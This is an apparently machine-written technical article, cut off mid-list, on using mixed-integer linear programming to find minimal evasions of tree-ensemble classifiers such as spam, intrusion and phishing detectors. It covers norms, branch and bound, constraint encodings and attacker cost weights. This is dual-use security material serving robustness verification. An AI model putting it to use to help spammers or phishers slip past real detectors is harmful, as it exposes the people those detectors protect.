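# Mixed-integer linear programming for minimal evasion of tree ensembles

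## Tree ensembles, evasion and integer programming

Minimal evasion is the problem of finding the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier put it in a different class. For tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, this problem can be solved exactly by writing the whole model as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and giving it to a general-purpose solver. A MILP minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proposed this program in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which they first circulated in 2015 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016. In August 2015, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015) presented a closely related integer program in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*. Their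 program finds the cheapest change that moves an input into a desired class, and they intended it for medical and business advice rather than attacks.

Tree ensembles are still a standard choice for tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) calls them the strongest and most widely used option for the features that intrusion detectors extract from network traffic, and uses the 2016 program to check two ensembles.

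### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts an input by a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, and the input goes one way if the feature is below the threshold and the other way if not. The input ends up in a leaf, which holds a number that is the tree's output. Some trees combine several features in one comparison, but Kantchelian and colleagues leave them out, noting that ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take a lot of computation to build.

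One tree is rarely accurate enough on its own. A random forest combines many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data and often limited to a random subset of the features at each split. In Leo Breiman's original version, every tree casts one vote for a class. The Python library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' probabilities, as its *Ensembles* guide explains. The two rules can give different answers. If three trees give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 that a message is spam, the vote is two to one against spam, but the average is 0.57, so the message counts as spam. Computing exact distances therefore requires using the deployed model's rule.

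Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their leaf values. For two classes, the sign of the sum decides the class, and a sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability.

Take a toy spam filter with two features, the length of a message in sentences (x₁) and the age of the sending account in months (x₂), and two trees:

- Tree 1 outputs +0.9 if x₁ < 7. Otherwise it outputs +0.2 if x₁ < 8, and −0.7 if not.
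- Tree 2 outputs +0.3 if x₂ < 6, and −0.5 if not.

A positive sum means spam. A message of 5 sentences from a 4-month-old account scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.77, so the filter blocks it.

A forest can be written in the same form. If we subtract one half from each tree's probability and add up the results, the forest predicts spam exactly when the sum is positive (0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the example above). *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the popular boosting library XGBoost, even says that random forests and boosted trees are the same model and differ only in how they are trained. Because they share this form, a single mixed-integer program can handle both.

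### The evasion problem and four ways to measure a change

Write c(x) for the class that the model gives to an input x. Kantchelian and colleagues state the evasion problem as:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

Any x′ that meets the condition is an evading example. The minimal evasion distance, r*, is the smallest distance from x to an evading example. The function d represents the effort an attacker needs to make the change, and Kantchelian and colleagues use four versions of it. The table applies each version to two ways of getting the toy message past the filter: lengthening it to 8 sentences, or lengthening it to 7 and sending it from a 6-month-old account.

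| Distance | What it measures | 8 sentences, 4 months | 7 sentences, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many features change | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 3 | 4 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | 3 | 2.83 |
| L-infinity | the largest change to any one feature | 3 | 2 |

Both changes work (the sums are −0.4 and −0.3), but which one is minimal depends on the distance used. L0 and L1 favour the change to one feature, while L2 and L-infinity favour the change spread over two. A model's robustness is therefore defined only for a given norm. Something like L0 suits a spammer whose effort grows with each field altered. L-infinity suits images, where a faint change to every pixel may escape notice.

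Distances also depend on the units of each feature. The table treats adding a sentence to a message and adding a month to an account's age as equal efforts, though they are not obviously equal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 so that distances on different datasets are comparable. The choice of norm matters less when every feature is either 0 or 1, because minimising L1 or L2 is then the same as minimising L0. L-infinity is 1 for any change to such features, so it can't distinguish small changes from large ones.

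### Why gradients fail and why the problem is still finite

The usual way to attack a neural network is to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest, and to step that way. On a tree ensemble this gets nowhere. Lengthen the toy message from 5 sentences to 6 and the score stays at 1.2. It stays there until the message reaches 7 sentences, where it drops at once to 0.5. The model is a step function, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it does not exist. (The gradient in "gradient boosting" is something else: during training, the slope of the error with respect to the model's predictions, not with respect to the input.)

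Lack of smoothness doesn't protect tree models from evasion. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that it might lead people to think them more robust than neural networks, but presents experiments in which attacks compromise them just as easily. Those attacks search by trial, using only the model's outputs, and can stop too early. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) attributes this to the rugged decision boundary, and the same problem occurs in the toy filter. Suppose a search using the L2 distance arrives at 8 sentences and 4 months, at distance 3. Cutting a sentence makes the filter classify the message as spam again, and changing the account's age only adds distance. No small step leads to a closer evasion, even though the point at distance 2.83 is one.

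What rescues exactness is that the steps lie in known places. The thresholds 7 and 8 cut the first feature into three intervals and the threshold 6 cuts the second into two, which makes six boxes, each with a single score:

| | x₁ < 7 | 7 ≤ x₁ < 8 | x₁ ≥ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ < 6 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| x₂ ≥ 6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Every point in a box gets the same prediction, so only the point nearest to x matters. To find it, we keep each feature that already lies in the box's interval for that feature and move each of the others to the closer end of its interval, or just inside if the interval excludes that end point. This reduces the search from infinitely many inputs to a finite number of boxes. In the toy case, we compare the three boxes with negative scores and take the closest.

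The difficulty is the number of boxes, which *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) calculates by adding one to the number of distinct thresholds on each feature and multiplying the results. Twenty features with nine thresholds each give 10²⁰ boxes. An image of 28 by 28 pixels with one threshold per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴, a number with 237 digits.

The problem is easy for a single tree because each leaf is one box, and Chen and colleagues show that checking every leaf gives r* in time proportional to the size of the tree. It is harder for an ensemble because the leaves that favor evasion in different trees may be incompatible. For example, no input can reach both a leaf that requires x₁ below 7 and one that requires x₁ above 8. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete for arbitrary ensembles, so no algorithm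 is fast on every ensemble unless P = NP. An exact method must therefore rule out huge numbers of boxes without visiting them.

### Linear programs, integer variables and branch and bound

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve very large linear programs quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. This makes it far more expressive, because a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a yes-or-no decision, but also much harder to solve.

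The toy filter under the L1 distance makes a small example. Let a be 1 if the message reaches 7 sentences, b be 1 if it reaches 8, and c be 1 if the account reaches 6 months; each is 0 otherwise. Reaching 7 sentences costs 2 and lowers the score by 0.7. Going on to 8 costs 1 more and lowers it by another 0.9. The older account costs 2 and lowers it by 0.8. The score must fall by at least 1.2, so the program is:

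minimise 2a + b + 2c

subject to 0.7a + 0.9b + 0.8c ≥ 1.2, b ≤ a, and a, b, c each equal to 0 or 1.

The constraint b ≤ a excludes a message that has 8 sentences without having 7. (Three variables are enough only because each toy tree looks at a single feature; trees that mix features need further variables for their leaves.)

Solvers begin by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program called the linear relaxation. The variables a, b and c may then take any value from 0 to 1, and the best choice is a = b = 0.75 and c = 0, which gives an objective value of 2.25. No message can cross three quarters of a threshold, but every solution to the original problem is also allowed in the relaxation, so the true minimum cannot be less than 2.25.

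The solver then uses branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised at the London School of Economics in 1960. The solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two.

1. With a = 0, b must be 0 too, and c alone can lower the score by only 0.8. This branch has no solution and the solver discards it.
2. With a = 1, the relaxation gives b = 0.56 and a cost of 2.56. Nothing cheaper than 2.56 can exist any more. Since b is fractional, the solver splits again.
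3. With a = 1 and b = 1, the relaxation sets c = 0 at a cost of 3. All the values are whole, so this is a genuine solution.
4. With a = 1 and b = 0, the relaxation costs 3.25. Whatever whole-number solutions this branch contains cost at least that much, which is worse than 3, and the solver discards the branch without looking inside.

The answer is 3, the L1 entry in the table of distances. Step 4 makes the method useful, because in a real model one such cut can remove an enormous number of boxes.

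The incumbent is the best feasible solution the search has found so far, and its objective value is an upper limit on the true minimum. The best bound is the largest lower limit proved so far. Kantchelian and colleagues used the Gurobi solver, and Gurobi's guide *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes the best bound as the smallest relaxation value among the current leaves of the search tree. In the example, the best bound rises from 2.25 to 2.56 to 3. When the incumbent's value equals the best bound, the solver has proved the incumbent optimal. If the solver runs out of time first, the optimum still lies between the two values.

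### Attacks, verifiers and exact methods

Computing r* exactly is slow for large models, and much of the literature computes bounds instead. An attack searches for any evading example, and the distance to the one it finds is an upper bound on r*. Finding one at distance 4, for example, shows that r* is at most 4 but does not rule out a closer one. A verifier proves that no evading example lies within some radius, which makes that radius a lower bound on r*. The linear relaxation of the 2016 program is a crude verifier. An exact method tightens the two bounds until they are equal.

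Chen and colleagues ran all of these on one boosted model for breast-cancer data, using L-infinity distances with features scaled from 0 to 1 and averaging over 500 inputs. The attack found evading examples at an average distance of 0.221, while the MILP gave the true minimum, 0.210. Their own verifier guaranteed a lower bound of 0.208, and the linear relaxation only 0.064. The attack and the linear relaxation alone would therefore place the true average only between 0.064 and 0.221, a more than threefold range. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and a weak verifier makes it look less robust.

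A failed attack on a tree ensemble is particularly hard to interpret, because the ensemble may be robust or the attack may be unsuited to trees. Zaro computed gradient attacks on a separate neural network and tried the resulting inputs on several intrusion detectors. At the largest change allowed, the detection rate of one neural detector fell to 75.8%, while a random forest still caught almost everything. Further searches, including one based on the trees' own thresholds, also barely lowered the forest's detection rate, but they altered one feature at a time and might have missed combinations. Zaro then used the budget version of the MILP, which determines whether any evading example exists within a fixed distance, without searching for the nearest one. On a sample of the attack traffic, the solver proved for at least 98.8% of cases that the forest would detect every permitted variation.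 This showed that the forest was robust to these changes, which failed attacks alone could not have established.

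## Turning the trees into linear constraints

An input's score depends only on its box, which is determined by how its features compare with the thresholds. An exact search can therefore work with the results of these comparisons and leave the feature values until the end. Kantchelian and colleagues use this fact in their program, which represents each comparison as a variable that equals 0 or 1 and each tree as a set of linear constraints.

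Two small trees with features a and b are enough to show all the parts:

- Tree 1 outputs −1 if a < 1.8, and +2 if not.
- Tree 2 outputs −1 if a < 1. Otherwise it outputs −1 if b < 1, and +2 if not.

The original input is a = 0, b = 0. Both trees output −1, so the score is −2 and the model predicts the negative class. An evading example needs a positive score.

### Variables for the comparisons

A predicate is the comparison at an internal node, such as a < 1.8. The program has one 0/1 variable for each distinct predicate. The variable equals 1 if the changed input satisfies the predicate and 0 otherwise. The example has three predicate variables: p₁ for a < 1, p₂ for a < 1.8 and q for b < 1.

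Nodes in different trees of a large ensemble often split on the same feature at the same threshold, and these nodes share one variable. If a third tree also tested a < 1, its node would use p₁ again. Sharing makes the program smaller and prevents solutions in which a is below 1 for one tree but not for another. A feature that is always 0 or 1 needs only one variable, because every threshold between 0 and 1 separates the same two values.

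Different thresholds on the same feature need different variables, but these are not independent. Any value below 1 is also below 1.8, so p₁ = 1 requires p₂ = 1, which the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ expresses. For a feature with K thresholds in increasing order, the general form is:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

These K − 1 inequalities leave K + 1 possible patterns, each a run of zeros followed by a run of ones (either run may be empty). Each pattern corresponds to one of the K + 1 intervals into which the thresholds divide the feature's range.

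Without the ordering, the solver could return false evasions. If it set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, tree 2 would output −1, as if a were below 1, and tree 1 would output +2, as if a were at least 1.8. The total of +1 would look like a successful attack, but no value of a produces it.

### Variables for the leaves

Each leaf also has a variable between 0 and 1. In tree 1, ℓ₁ stands for the leaf with a < 1.8 and ℓ₂ for the leaf with a ≥ 1.8. In tree 2, ℓ₃ stands for the leaf with a < 1, ℓ₄ for the leaf with a ≥ 1 and b < 1, and ℓ₅ for the leaf with a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1. An input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so the leaf variables of each tree sum to 1.

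Two inequalities at every internal node tie the leaves to the predicates. If p is the node's predicate variable, they are:

- (sum of the leaf variables on the node's true side) ≤ p
- (sum of the leaf variables on the node's false side) ≤ 1 − p

The first inequality sets every leaf on the true side to 0 when p = 0, and the second sets every leaf on the false side to 0 when p = 1.

The constraints below the root are inequalities because an input might not reach a given node. In tree 2, the original input (0, 0) goes to ℓ₃ and skips the test b < 1. Its value of b satisfies that test, so q = 1, but ℓ₄ = 0. The equation ℓ₄ = q would therefore exclude this input. Every input passes through the root, so Kantchelian and colleagues use equations there.

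### The mislabel constraint

Since one leaf variable per tree equals 1 and the rest equal 0, multiplying each leaf variable by its leaf's value and adding up the results gives the ensemble's score. Write vᵢ for the value of leaf i. If the original score is negative, the mislabel constraint is:

Σ vᵢℓᵢ ≥ 0

If the original score is positive, the sign turns round and the constraint becomes Σ vᵢℓᵢ ≤ 0.

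Ties need some care. Kantchelian and colleagues assign the positive class only to scores above zero, so the first version also admits a score of exactly zero, which leaves the class unchanged. Exact ties are unlikely when the leaf values are arbitrary decimals, but they are common in a forest with an even number of voting trees. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, avoid the problem by requiring a small positive margin. (A counterfactual, in their sense, is the smallest change that would have given someone a different decision, such as a loan approval.)

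### The two-tree program in full

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Predicate variables | p₁, p₂, q each equal to 0 or 1 |
| Leaf variables | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃, ℓ₄, ℓ₅ each between 0 and 1 |
| Order of the thresholds on a | p₁ ≤ p₂ |
| Tree 1, one leaf | ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = 1 |
| Tree 1, root (a < 1.8) | ℓ₁ = p₂ and ℓ₂ = 1 − p₂ |
| Tree 2, one leaf | ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅ = 1 |
| Tree 2, root (a < 1) | ℓ₃ = p₁ and ℓ₄ + ℓ₅ = 1 − p₁ |
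| Tree 2, second node (b < 1) | ℓ₄ ≤ q and ℓ₅ ≤ 1 − q |
| Mislabel | −ℓ₁ + 2ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ − ℓ₄ + 2ℓ₅ ≥ 0 |

Three 0/1 variables have eight combinations. The ordering constraint removes the two with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and the other six match the six boxes:

| Region | p₁, p₂, q | Leaves equal to 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a < 1, b < 1 | 1, 1, 1 | ℓ₁, ℓ₃ | −2 |
| a < 1, b ≥ 1 | 1, 1, 0 | ℓ₁, ℓ₃ | −2 |
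| 1 ≤ a < 1.8, b < 1 | 0, 1, 1 | ℓ₁, ℓ₄ | −2 |
| 1 ≤ a < 1.8, b ≥ 1 | 0, 1, 0 | ℓ₁, ℓ₅ | +1 |
| a ≥ 1.8, b < 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ℓ₂, ℓ₄ | +1 |
| a ≥ 1.8, b ≥ 1 | 0, 0, 0 | ℓ₂, ℓ₅ | +4 |

Inputs in the last three regions evade the ensemble. The points in these regions closest to the original input are (1, 1), (1.8, 0) and (1.8, 1). The point (1.8, 1) is never closer than (1.8, 0), and the choice between (1, 1) and (1.8, 0) depends on the norm used in the objective. Raising only a or only b to 1 leaves the score at −2, so a search that keeps only single changes that improve the score would miss (1, 1).

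### Why the leaf variables can be continuous

Only the predicate variables must be integers, but this is enough to make every leaf variable 0 or 1. To see why, suppose the predicate variables are all 0 or 1, and follow the input down one tree.

1. If the root's predicate variable is 1, the leaf variables on the false side sum to at most 1 − 1 = 0. None of them can be negative, so all of them are 0. If the predicate variable is 0, the leaf variables on the true side are all 0 for the same reason.
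2. Move to the child on the other side, where leaves can still be non-zero, and repeat the argument there. Each step sets to 0 all the leaves on the side that the input does not take.
3. The walk ends at the leaf that the input reaches. Every other leaf variable in the tree is now 0 and the sum is 1, so this leaf variable must equal 1.

These values also satisfy the rest of the tree's constraints. At a node on the path, the variable equal to 1 is on the side that the predicate variable allows. At a node off the path, both sums are 0, which is never more than p or 1 − p.

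Every setting of the predicate variables therefore determines the leaf variables, which take the values the real trees would produce. If the setting satisfies the ordering constraints, it describes a real input, because we can pick each feature's value from its interval without affecting the others. The feasible solutions thus correspond one to one with the boxes that satisfy the mislabel constraint, so the program covers every evasion and includes only real ones.

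Kantchelian and colleagues declare the leaf variables continuous to speed up solving. Branch and bound splits the problem only on variables that must be whole numbers, so in the example it has three variables to choose from instead of eight.

### Big-M constants and why the encoding avoids them

Integer programs often contain an inequality that should apply only when some 0/1 variable equals 1. The usual way to switch it off is a big-M constant, a number large enough to make the inequality harmless when the variable is 0. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, give an example from a different tree encoding, which keeps the feature value w as a variable. The feature runs from 0 to 10, and y equals 1 if the input takes the branch for w ≤ 5. With M = 15, the constraint is:

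w ≤ 5 + 15(1 − y)

If y = 1, the constraint limits w to at most 5. If y = 0, it limits w to at most 20, which is always true. In the linear relaxation, however, y can be a fraction. At y = 2/3 the constraint allows any w up to 10, so it has no effect, even though the input is two thirds of the way into the branch for small values. Constraints this loose tend to give weak lower bounds, so it is best to use the smallest valid M. Here M = 5 would also be valid, and at y = 2/3 it would limit w to about 6.7.

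The encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues avoids big-M constants because it has no variables for feature values. Thresholds determine only the order of the predicate variables, and the tree constraints compare sums of variables that all lie between 0 and 1. For example, the number 1.8 does not occur in the constraints of the two-tree program. The drawback is that the solver returns an interval for each feature, and we then have to pick the closest point in it. The relaxation can also still have fractional solutions.

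The approach requires each node to test a single feature. If a node tests a + b, ordering the thresholds cannot relate that test to tests on a alone. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, handle such nodes with big-M constraints and derive a small constant for each. For the test a + b ≤ 1, with both features between 0 and 1, the sum can exceed the limit by at most 1, so M = 1.

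### How large the program gets

A full tree of depth D has 2^D leaves and 2^D − 1 internal nodes. For T such trees, the counts are:

| | T trees of depth D | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 1,000 trees, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate variables (at most) | T(2^D − 1) | 15,000 | 63,000 |
| Leaf variables | T·2^D | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Sum-to-one constraints | T | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Node constraints | 2T(2^D − 1) | 30,000 | 126,000 |
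| Ordering constraints (at most) | T(2^D − 1) − 1 | 14,999 | 62,999 |
| Mislabel constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All constraints (at most) | T(3·2^D − 2) | 46,000 | 190,000 |

The two numerical columns use the dimensions of boosted models that Kantchelian and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Two extra levels of depth make the program about four times as large.

The number of predicate variables is a maximum because nodes can share them, which can make the program much smaller. If the 28-by-28 images had only black and white pixels, the program would need at most 784 predicate variables for any number of trees, and no ordering constraints. The experiment used greyscale images, where each pixel can have many thresholds.

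The formulas in D give counts that are far too high for deep trees, because deep trees are rarely full. Counting leaves is better, since a tree with L leaves has L − 1 internal nodes whatever its shape. The random forest in the same experiment had 80 trees of depth up to 22. A full tree of that depth would have about 4.2 million leaves, but each leaf must contain at least one of the 11,876 training images, so no tree in the forest could have more than 11,876 leaves.

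The program is therefore never much larger than the model, and a computer can write it down quickly. Solving it is harder, and how hard depends partly on the number of binary (0/1) variables. Parmentier and Vidal found a way to use fewer of them. An input visits only one node at each level of a tree, so one left-or-right variable per level can describe its path. A tree of depth D then needs D binary variables, which makes 4,000 for the depth-4 model and 6,000 for the depth-6 model. The variables that describe the features can be continuous. The older encoding sometimes needs fewer binary variables, such as 784 when the pixels are black and white.

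### Random forests and other decision thresholds

A random forest needs no new constraints, because subtracting one half from each leaf's probability turns the forest into a sum of leaf values. If the decision threshold is another number t, we subtract t instead. At a threshold of 0.6, three trees with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the forest no longer classifies the message as spam. If each tree casts one vote, every probability is 0 or 1, so under majority rule the leaf values are −0.5 and +0.5.

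Boosted trees apply a sigmoid to their sum, so the threshold has to go through the inverse sigmoid. A filter that blocks messages above a probability of 0.8 compares the sum with ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, instead of with zero. Some boosted models also add a constant to the sum before the first tree. The converted threshold and the constant both go into the mislabel constraint, and the tree constraints don't change.

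### More than two classes

A model with several classes computes a score for each and predicts the class with the highest. An input that gets any other class counts as evading, as it does for Chen and colleagues, so we can find r* by solving one program for each other class. If y is the original class and c is the target, the mislabel constraint becomes:

(score of c) − (score of y) ≥ 0

The smallest optimum among these programs is r*. The model scores some class c highest on the nearest evading example, so that example is feasible in the program for c. Conversely, in any feasible solution some class scores at least as high as y, so apart from ties the model no longer predicts y. The model doesn't have to predict the target class. If the scores are 2.0 for y, 2.1 for the target c and 2.5 for a third class, the model predicts the third class, which is still an evasion.

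Boosting libraries usually grow a separate tree for each class in every round. When they do, each program needs only the trees for the original class y and the target class c. With ten classes and 100 rounds, the model has 1,000 trees, but each of the nine programs contains just 200. In a random forest, every leaf holds probabilities for all the classes, so each program needs every tree. A leaf's value is then its probability for c minus its probability for y, so a leaf with 0.3 for c and 0.6 for y has the value −0.3.

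Writing a separate program for each target makes big-M constants unnecessary. A single program would have a 0/1 variable for each target and use big-M constants to let that variable switch on the target's constraint.

An attacker who wants one particular class faces a stricter problem, because that class has to score higher than all the others. Parmentier and Vidal solve this version with one constraint for each competing class, as do Khouna and colleagues. The program must include the trees of every class, and the minimal distance is equal to or larger than when any change of class is enough.

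### Earlier and later programs for the same trees

The 2015 program of Cui and colleagues is close to this encoding. As Parmentier and Vidal restate it, that program already had a variable for each leaf, made the leaf variables of each tree sum to 1, and added up leaf values to obtain the forest's decision. Kantchelian and colleagues seem not to have known of it, since the only earlier work on evading tree ensembles they mention is a genetic algorithm for disguising malicious PDF files.

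The two programs describe features in equivalent ways. Cui and colleagues use a 0/1 variable for each interval between thresholds, and exactly one of a feature's interval variables equals 1. In the two-tree example, the variable for 1 ≤ a < 1.8 would equal p₂ − p₁. The ordering constraints are equivalent to requiring that no interval variable be negative. Khouna and colleagues use a third description, a whole number that counts the thresholds the feature's value has reached. It suits their constraint-programming solver, which accepts if-then rules directly rather than as linear inequalities.

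What differs in substance is the link between features and leaves. Cui and colleagues have one constraint per leaf, which limits the leaf variable to the fraction of comparisons on its path that the input passes. The path to ℓ₅ in the example requires a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, so the constraint is:

ℓ₅ ≤ ½(1 − p₁) + ½(1 − q)

An input with a = 1.2 and b = 0 passes one of the two comparisons, so ℓ₅ can be as high as ½. If ℓ₄ is also ½, tree 2 outputs ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, whereas the real tree outputs −1. The program must therefore restrict the leaf variables to whole numbers as well. The 2016 encoding includes the constraint ℓ₅ ≤ 1 − q, which directly forces ℓ₅ to 0 for this input.

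In the 2016 encoding of any tree, a leaf variable cannot exceed the limit set by any comparison on its path, so it cannot exceed the average of those limits either. The node inequalities therefore imply Cui and colleagues' constraints, but the example shows that the converse is false.

The inequalities at each node also make the program sparser. For a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 trained on census data, Parmentier and Vidal counted 163,605 non-zero coefficients in their own implementation of Cui and colleagues' program. In the 2016 encoding of 100 full trees of that depth, each of the 3,200 leaf variables appears in five node constraints, one sum and the mislabel constraint, giving 22,400 coefficients. The predicate variables add at most about 12,400 more, so the total is below 35,000. Cui and colleagues anticipated the general design, but not the node inequalities or the continuous leaf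 variables that these allow. Their version remained in use, and *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) extended it with an objective that penalises unrealistic changes.

In operations research, Velibor Mišić used almost the same tree constraints as the 2016 encoding to find the input that maximises an ensemble's prediction, such as the prices with the highest predicted profit. As Biggs and Perakis present it, his program has a 0/1 variable for each threshold in the same order, leaf variables that sum to 1, and the same two inequalities at every node. The only visible difference in the tree constraints is at the root, where Kantchelian and colleagues use equations and Mišić uses inequalities.

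The two sets of tree constraints are equivalent despite this difference. Let A be the sum of the leaf variables on the root's true side and B the sum on its false side. Mišić's constraints require A ≤ p and B ≤ 1 − p. Every leaf lies on one side or the other, so A + B = 1. If A were less than p, then A + B would be less than p + (1 − p) = 1, a contradiction, so A = p and B = 1 − p. This holds even when p is fractional, so the two sets also have the same linear relaxation.

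Results about how tight Mišić's tree constraints are therefore also apply to the evasion program's tree constraints. They don't show how tight the whole evasion program is, because it also has a mislabel constraint, which Mišić's program lacks. The left side of this constraint is the score that Mišić's program maximises, and the constraint can itself create fractional solutions.

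## Turning the distance and the attacker's limits into linear expressions

The constraints so far pick out the boxes that evade the model. To find the nearest one, the program also needs an objective that gives the distance from the original input to each box. Since the program has no variables for feature values, this distance has to be a weighted sum of predicate variables. This works even for L2, which squares each change, because the smallest change that moves a feature into a given interval is a fixed number that we can square before the solver starts.

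### The cost of reaching an interval

Take one feature with original value x and thresholds τ₁ < … < τ_K. Number its intervals from 0 to K, so that interval m starts at τ_m and ends just before τ_{m+1}. (Interval 0 has no lower end and interval K has no upper end.) Let c_m be the cheapest cost of moving the feature into interval m. If x lies in interval j, then:

- c_j = 0, because the feature can stay where it is.
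- For an interval above x, the feature must rise to τ_m, a change of τ_m − x.
- For an interval below x, the feature must fall to just under τ_{m+1}, a change of essentially x − τ_{m+1}.

A change to a feature adds its size to the distance under L1, the square of its size under squared L2, and 1 under L0, whatever its size.

In interval m, the predicate variables p₁ to p_m equal 0 and the rest equal 1. The feature's cost is then:

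c_K + Σ (c_{i−1} − c_i) pᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, K

To check this, suppose the feature lands in interval m. Only the terms from i = m + 1 onwards remain, and they add up to:

(c_m − c_{m+1}) + (c_{m+1} − c_{m+2}) + … + (c_{K−1} − c_K) = c_m − c_K

The intermediate terms cancel, and adding c_K leaves c_m, the cost we wanted. The squares affect only the constants, so the expression is linear in the variables.

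Kantchelian and colleagues obtain the same weights by solving a triangular system of equations. Some indices in the printed system are off by one, and using it as printed would assign a nonzero distance to leaving a feature unchanged. The error does not affect their worked example, whose squared-L2 objective is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. The formula above gives the same objective, with squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 for the intervals of one feature and 4 and 0 for those of the other.

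The costs c_m can be any numbers, so they can include, for example, a fixed cost for changing a feature plus a cost per unit of change. Khouna and colleagues use the same idea in their constraint-programming model, which looks up each interval's cost in a table. Parmentier and Vidal use a telescoping sum for L1, but for L2 they keep the feature's value as a variable and square it, which makes their program quadratic.

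The formula requires the total cost to be a sum of separate costs for each feature. The Mahalanobis distance, which Cui and colleagues used in 2015, doesn't fit because it accounts for correlations by multiplying the changes in different features together.

### Objectives for the four distances

For L0, every interval except the original one costs 1, so nearly all the weights are zero. If the original value lies in interval j, the feature's cost is:

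1 + p_j − p_{j+1}

Here we set p₀ = 0 and p_{K+1} = 1. If some features take more effort to change than others, we multiply each feature's expression by its own weight. For L1 and squared L2, we substitute the costs into the general formula and sum over all features. Minimising squared L2 gives the same input as minimising L2, and the square root of the optimum is the L2 distance.

L-infinity is a maximum, so it needs one more continuous variable, t. Each feature gets a constraint that its L1 cost is at most t, and the objective is to minimise t. At the optimum, t equals the largest change. Features that move by less than t don't affect the objective, so the solver may return an input with needless changes to some of them.

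In the two-tree example, the original input is (0, 0), p₁ and p₂ stand for a < 1 and a < 1.8, and q stands for b < 1. Under squared L2, the three intervals of a cost 0, 1 and 3.24, so this feature contributes 3.24 − p₁ − 2.24p₂. The other feature contributes 1 − q. The table gives all four objectives and their values at the closest point of each evading box:

| Distance | Objective | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0) | (1.8, 1) |
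|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 − p₁ − q | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 2.8 − p₁ − 0.8p₂ − q | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Squared L2 | 4.24 − p₁ − 2.24p₂ − q | 2 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| L-infinity | t | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The two extra constraints for L-infinity are:

1.8 − p₁ − 0.8p₂ ≤ t and 1 − q ≤ t

Minimizing L0 or L1 therefore gives a = 1.8 and leaves b unchanged, at distances of 1 and 1.8 respectively. Minimizing L2 or L-infinity gives a = b = 1, at distances of √2 ≈ 1.41 and 1. All four programs have the same tree constraints and mislabel constraint.

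### Costs that depend on the feature and the direction

A norm charges the same for one unit of any feature, up or down, but attackers rarely face such even prices. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that a spammer can buy a new domain name more cheaply than rent a new server. They replace L1 with a weighted sum that has one weight for raising each feature and another for lowering it. Their formula includes a switch for the direction of the change. In the 2016 encoding the interval already determines the direction, so the weights go straight into the costs:

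- c_m = w⁺(τ_m − x) for intervals above x
- c_m = w⁻(x − τ_{m+1}) for intervals below x

Changing the weights can change which point is optimal. In the two-tree example, if a unit of b counts half as much as a unit of a, the point (1, 1) becomes a better solution than (1.8, 0), because its distance is 1.5 and the other's is still 1.8.

Chen, Wang and colleagues applied their objective to a detector of spam links on Twitter. They rated the cost of raising and of lowering each of its 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high, and one of their schedules gives these ratings weights of 1, 2, 4 and infinity. One feature is the average number of domains on the servers that host the spam pages. Raising it has a negligible cost, but lowering it has a high cost because the spammer would need more servers from hosts that tolerate abuse.

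The choice of objective changed which model looked more robust. Under the schedule above, the minimal evasion had an average objective value of 0.106 for a model trained to account for these costs and 0.080 for a model trained to resist L-infinity changes. Under plain L1 the order was reversed, with averages of 0.043 and 0.046 respectively.

Setting those costs takes judgement. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, base theirs on time: one unit is a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units are a change that takes weeks. Each of their 30 features is −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker can only move features upwards. A step up costs 1 for surface features such as a page's links and 4 for infrastructure such as the age of the domain. In the 2016 encoding, features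 that start at −1 would contribute these terms:

- Surface feature: 2 − p₁ − p₂
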